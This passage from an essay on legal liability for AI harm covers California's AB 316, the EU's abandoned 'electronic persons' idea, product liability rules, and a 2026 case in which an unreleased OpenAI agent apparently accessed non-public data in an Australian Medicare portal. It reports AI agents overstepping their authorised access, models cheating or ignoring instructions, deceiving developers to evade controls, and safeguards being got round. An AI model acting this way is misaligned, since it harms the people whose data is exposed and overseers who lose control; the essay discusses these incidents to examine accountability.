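- Causation: she was already ill and would have got worse on the right dose.
- Foreseeability: no careful developer could have predicted that the agent would make this mistake.
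- Comparative fault: the care home was partly to blame because a nurse should have checked the delivery.

After the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill, the Senate spelled out that defendants could still make these arguments. The two groups had feared that the bill would stop a defendant from presenting any evidence about an AI system.

A company can still use much of the autonomy argument by claiming that the harm was unforeseeable. The law treats "the agent did it by itself" and "nobody could have known the agent would do it" as different defences, but the same expert witness could support both. Years of public warnings about misalignment make the second defence harder to win, however. A developer that has published reports on how its models cheat or ignore their instructions can't easily tell a jury that it had no idea they might.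 In such a case, talk of uncontrolled AI works against the company if the family's lawyer knows about the reports.

The argument about comparative fault can move blame from a company to the people nearest to the harm, as many of the mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues did when they could no longer blame the AI. Colorado addressed part of this problem in a 2026 law that, in certain discrimination cases, divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. Nguyen and colleagues suggest going further by applying joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a jury finds her 1% at fault, a wealthy company 1% and a user with no money 98%. If each defendant owes only its own share, she can collect $1,000 from the company and probably nothing from the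 user. Under joint and several liability, she can collect $99,000 from the company. This is hard on a company that was barely at fault, but otherwise a victim who was no more at fault bears nearly the whole loss.

AB 316 applies only to civil suits, so it does not help a prosecutor who has to prove that someone at a company intended a break-in.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament made the clearest official attempt to hold AI itself responsible for harm. It asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they caused.

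The idea of an electronic person is less strange than it sounds, because companies are legal persons too. That is why a customer can sue an airline without suing its shareholders. Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, so its aim was to get victims paid. If an electronic person had to hold enough money or insurance, someone it injured might recover damages more easily than by arguing for years about which of several firms had been careless.

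The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that same year in *Of, for, and by the people*. They accepted that lawmakers could make a robot a legal person, since the law can give that status to almost anything. But they thought it would be morally unnecessary and would invite abuse. People could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and no one could hold robots to account if they violated people's rights.

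Something like the first abuse happened with the International Tin Council, which more than twenty states had set up to steady the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, but the British courts held that the debts belonged to the council, a separate legal person with nothing left to pay them. The states later settled for a fraction of what the council owed. A company could get much the same result by giving its riskiest AI system legal personhood and very little money.

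Supporters could answer that the law should then require the system to have plenty of money. But that money would have to come from the people who built or used it, and the law can require them to pay or take out insurance without making the system a legal person.

The Commission never proposed such a status. In 2020 Parliament reversed its position and stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Critics of agent wording can fairly point out that Parliament once seriously considered holding machines liable because they act on their own. But Parliament was trying to help victims, and it dropped the idea after people had raised the same objections as these critics.

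### Liability without carelessness in Europe

The European Union has extended an old rule about defective products to software, including AI systems. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If the technology's complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its connection with the injury, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

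The directive comes close to settling Matthias's puzzle about the robot dog that learned to gallop and injured a child. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they have to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. An explanatory passage adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes, so nobody at the company needs to have foreseen the gallop. The parents would still have to show that the dog was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which doesn't seem difficult if a toy can knock a child over.

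One defence could still let a manufacturer rely on the machine's unpredictability. A manufacturer generally escapes liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is high because it depends on what anyone knew, including researchers outside the company.

The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to their property and the loss of personal data, but not for purely financial loss. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or Hugging Face, which is a company.

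A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of the others. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, and she suspects that the bank carelessly trained it on biased data. She would normally have to prove that the carelessness caused the refusal, which is very hard from outside the bank. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let a court presume that connection in some circumstances, once she had proved the carelessness. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry groups had opposed the proposal as an unnecessary burden on top of the EU's other rules. That is an ordinary argument against regulation, which a company can make about any product, whether or not the product has a mind.

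### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

A 2026 breach of Australian government websites is a closer test of the liability claim, because this time officials called the AI system rogue.

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics in a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency behind Robodebt, runs the portal. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicine, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September in an email to a public address.

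Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his appearance at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear.

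Kwon said the breach should not have happened, but press reports of his evidence are mostly about why OpenAI took so long to tell anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* quotes him as saying that people had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that he agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Jo Briskey, who chaired the hearing, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

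Critics of control talk warn against treating the breach as a technical matter. While engineers investigated what the agent had done, the people affected heard nothing. OpenAI could have asked what had happened and whom it had harmed at the same time, as the compatibility reply recommends, but for about a month it did not. Kwon said that the company now tells victims first and investigates with them. It alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

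Talk of a rogue AI does not seem to have distracted Australian politicians from OpenAI's responsibility. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI incidents, quotes a government press release about "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". In the same release, the government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Albanese also said he had complained to Altman directly.

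But OpenAI has faced no legal penalty in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's version of the story, states that the agent broke no current law. The federal police, however, told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law.

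Even with a report, prosecutors would have had a difficult case. Under Australia's federal criminal code, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI says it intended no such access. Politics may also have played a part, since the government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia and Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor. Both explanations would hold even if nobody had used the word "rogue".

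### Making it a crime to lose control

In November, the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach, and accepted all of them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one was that officials consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

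Australia already has an offence like this for bribery. If an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for a company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it, even if its directors didn't know about the bribe. The proposed offence would treat an AI model somewhat like that employee, describing the model as doing the act, but the company would be prosecuted. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

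An offence of this kind would also give a court reason to ask questions that the reports on Hugging Face left open. To decide whether a company took reasonable steps, the court would need to know what warnings staff received, who could have stopped the agents and who chose not to.

The proposal may never become law in this form. The recommendation is only to consider it, and the government, which has not published the review's findings, plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. Albanese has also promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties. But Bot Mutiny quotes Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, as saying that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He wants the people in charge of them to be criminally liable.

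Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack in September. Neither inquiry is a charge or a lawsuit. Texas has sued OpenAI and Altman, but over ChatGPT's safety for children.

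### Rules that name loss of control

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". One of the risks it lists is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which describes the model as the one acting. But the law places all the duties on developers, who must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns. If talk of uncontrolled AI mainly protected companies, laws written in that language should place lighter duties on them.

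The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A 2025 code of practice describes how they can comply and lists loss of control as one of four risks they must always consider. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still obey the Act.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

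| Measure | Is it binding? | What can happen to a developer that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, though the code of practice is voluntary | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | No | No legal penalty |
| Australia's planned AI law | Not yet in force | "Significant penalties", with no amounts so far |

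Talk of uncontrolled AI has clearly not stopped lawmakers from putting duties on companies, but it is less certain how much those duties matter. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents. The largest penalty for one violation of SB 53 is less than two days of that spending. The European fines could be far larger, but the Commission has only had the power to impose them since August 2026.

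These laws are also mainly about prevention and disclosure. A victim can't use California's SB 53 to claim compensation from a developer. She would have to bring an ordinary civil suit, where the state's AB 316 might help her, since it addresses who pays for harm a model has already caused.

Governments can act without any of this. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June after Amazon found a way round the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, including its own staff, until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. That was a heavier burden than anything in SB 53, and the government imposed it because it feared that people would misuse the models.

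Kahn and Forlini also quote Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, who called most existing regulation "fundamentally limited" because it doesn't cover models that companies use internally. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal ran on models that OpenAI had not released. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. However, a loss of control counts as a critical incident under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither break-in is known to have hurt anyone. A developer might still have to report such a break-in under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. But a company's lawyers could dispute at length whether that heading applies. Australia's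 review recommended considering a simpler rule, requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour and break-ins by AI agents by a deadline. At the October hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a duty to report.
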